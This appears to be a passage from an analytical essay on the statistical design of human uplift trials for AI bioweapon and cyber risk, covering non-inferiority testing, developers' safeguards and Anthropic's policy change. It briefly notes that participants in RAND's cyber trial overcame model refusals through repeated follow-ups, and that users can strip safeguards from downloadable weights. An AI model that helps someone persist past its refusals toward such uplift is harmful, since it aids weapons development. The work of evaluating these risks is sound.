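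Reporting standards did little to prompt researchers to consider these designs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, has only provisional recommendations for human uplift studies. These cover matters such as keeping AI out of the control group and giving participants a reason to try hard.

### Safeguards in place of proof

Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In effect, it followed the logic of a non-inferiority test, which assumes there is meaningful uplift until the evidence shows otherwise. But once the safeguards were in place, the company no longer needed to show that there was no uplift, so paying for a trial that might have settled the question would not have affected the release.

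Amazon did something similar after Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for radiological weapons. In response, the developers trained the model against the problem and updated its output filters. They then retested it under the same framework and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The retest matters because "no longer exceeds" is a claim of absence, and the framework was built to detect uplift. If the retest had fewer participants than the original, the model would have been more likely to clear it for that reason alone. A non-inferiority test is therefore still needed after safeguards are added, but it applies to the model with its safeguards. The margin is the same and the expected uplift is lower, so the test should be easier to pass. Refusals alone may not be enough. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the people with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40%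 of those needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed them down, but a patient attacker could presumably keep following up too.

For the newest models, the claim of no meaningful uplift may be false. Zhang and colleagues found about a fourfold gain on computer-based biology problems with models from 2025. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with access to AI as with the internet alone, according to *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Transformer's article on the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. A developer that expects results like these has no reason to fund a trial meant to show that there is no meaningful uplift.

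These explanations fit the leading companies well, because their models run on the companies' own servers behind filters. They don't fit developers who release downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Those developers most need to show that uplift is small, and Meta's trials of its downloadable models are among the least documented in the table.

### Anthropic's change of policy

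Anthropic's earlier policy tied each set of safeguards to a capability threshold, which a model had either crossed or not. Non-inferiority tests are well suited to yes-or-no questions like this. In 2026 Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies more on reports assessing overall risk. In explaining the change, the company said that evaluations may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that a developer may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity".

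Anthropic's decisions have followed that pattern. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons, but not its higher one, which concerns new weapons. It added protections against both kinds of weapon, so a more rigorous test of the higher threshold would not have changed the safeguards.

The new policy reduces the need for a verdict, because an uplift trial becomes one piece of evidence among several and no single margin decides the outcome. But it should increase the need for upper bounds, because estimating the overall risk requires knowing how large the uplift could be. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the observed ratio was 1.97 and the upper bound was perhaps 2.6. If those ratios carried over to real attacks, the model would add 0.97 times the existing harm at the estimate and 1.6 times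 at the bound. A risk report that used only the estimate could understate the extra harm by about 40%.

Anthropic's later assessments have so far relied more on expert opinion and on exercises without an internet-only arm, which give no bound on uplift. A weak null result can also pass more easily in an overall assessment than against a threshold, because readers can't see how much weight it was given.

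Outside pressure might restore demand for these designs. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models and that laws in New York and California require companies to report safety evaluations publicly. Aguirre and colleagues want governments to make developers report the uplift their models may provide. If such a rule required only that a study find no statistically significant uplift, a developer could satisfy it with a tiny trial. Walsh points out that a company funding its own study has an apparent conflict of interest, but a nonprofit or university may not get access to the unreleased model.

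### The case for description over testing

Some researchers think formal tests are the wrong tool. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory make the fullest case for this view in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1.

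On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only arm and three in the AI arm finished. After a second attempt, three people in the internet-only arm and four in the AI arm had finished, but chemical analysis confirmed the protein for only two and three of them, respectively.

They argue from this experience that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. A yes-or-no answer also hides the most useful information. In an earlier version of their exercise, a chatbot that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. That observation suggests a safeguard, such as having models refuse to give specific instructions for laboratory equipment, that no one could have derived from a p-value.

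They would rather split a task into independent segments, have everyone attempt each one, and record the number and type of mistakes and how people used the model. They add that nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a go or no-go decision, so nobody needs an unambiguous answer. Because a study takes weeks or months, they see no prospect of running one for every release. They instead propose a few large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to find the steps where uplift happens and turn them into benchmarks.

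Walsh partly supports this view, pointing out that RAND's teams may have failed for quite different reasons, a difference hidden by a single score, and that comparing their plans could have shown where to intervene. Righetti, who ran a formal trial, also doubts the value of clearing current models, and ends his post by urging people to "spend less time proving that today's AIs are safe" and more time working out how to tell when future ones are dangerous.

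The argument holds for small pilots. With five people per arm, the 90% interval for the first-attempt difference runs from about −9 to 70 percentage points by Newcombe's method, which is too wide for a test to be worthwhile. The argument is much less convincing for larger trials. Random assignment and larger samples are meant to deal with differences between people, and the confidence interval already allows for that variation. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves say that future work needs more participants to measure the size of uplift.

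Their rule for choosing a sample shows what can go wrong without power calculations. To catch a kind of success that happens about 1% of the time, they suggest starting with at least 100 people in the AI arm. A group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance would take 299 people.

Some of these studies now also inform release decisions, contrary to the claim that nobody makes go or no-go decisions with them. Beam's developers ran their trial to help assess the risk of releasing the model, and Gupta and colleagues say that their findings informed decisions about safeguards and deployment. Once a company cites a trial as a reason for release, readers need to know what the trial could have missed, and they can't learn that from a detailed description of ten people.

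One of their recommendations suits a study meant to detect uplift but conflicts with a non-inferiority test that uses a ratio margin. They want tasks that almost nobody in the internet-only arm can complete, so that any help from the model stands out. Such tasks are close to the worst case for the non-inferiority test, because the ratio then depends on a handful of successes. A team that wants to do both has to include some easier segments or state the margin as a difference.

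### The calls for equivalence testing

Vaccaro and colleagues take the opposite position. In January 2026 they called for equivalence tests, with bounds that matter for policy, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't address that asymmetry. They treat whether uplift occurred as a question a study can leave open, which is reasonable in basic research but less so just before a model's release.

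*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is milder. The ninth of its 33 guidelines, on sample size, ends by advising researchers who expect a null or small effect to "consider equivalence testing". Another recommends setting a threshold for practical significance before the analysis, which is most of what researchers need to define a margin. The guidelines also recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect came about. A trial can therefore collect the descriptions that Romero-Severson and colleagues want and still test against a margin. The recordings would also help show whether participants used the model well enough for a null result to be informative.

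These calls are recent, and most of the trials in the table were designed before them. RAND finished collecting its cyber data in the month that Vaccaro and colleagues published. Timing is a weaker excuse for the Beam trial. According to the guidelines, some teams will find it difficult to meet all of their demands, and adoption is expected to take roughly a decade, as it did for an earlier set of guidelines on open science.
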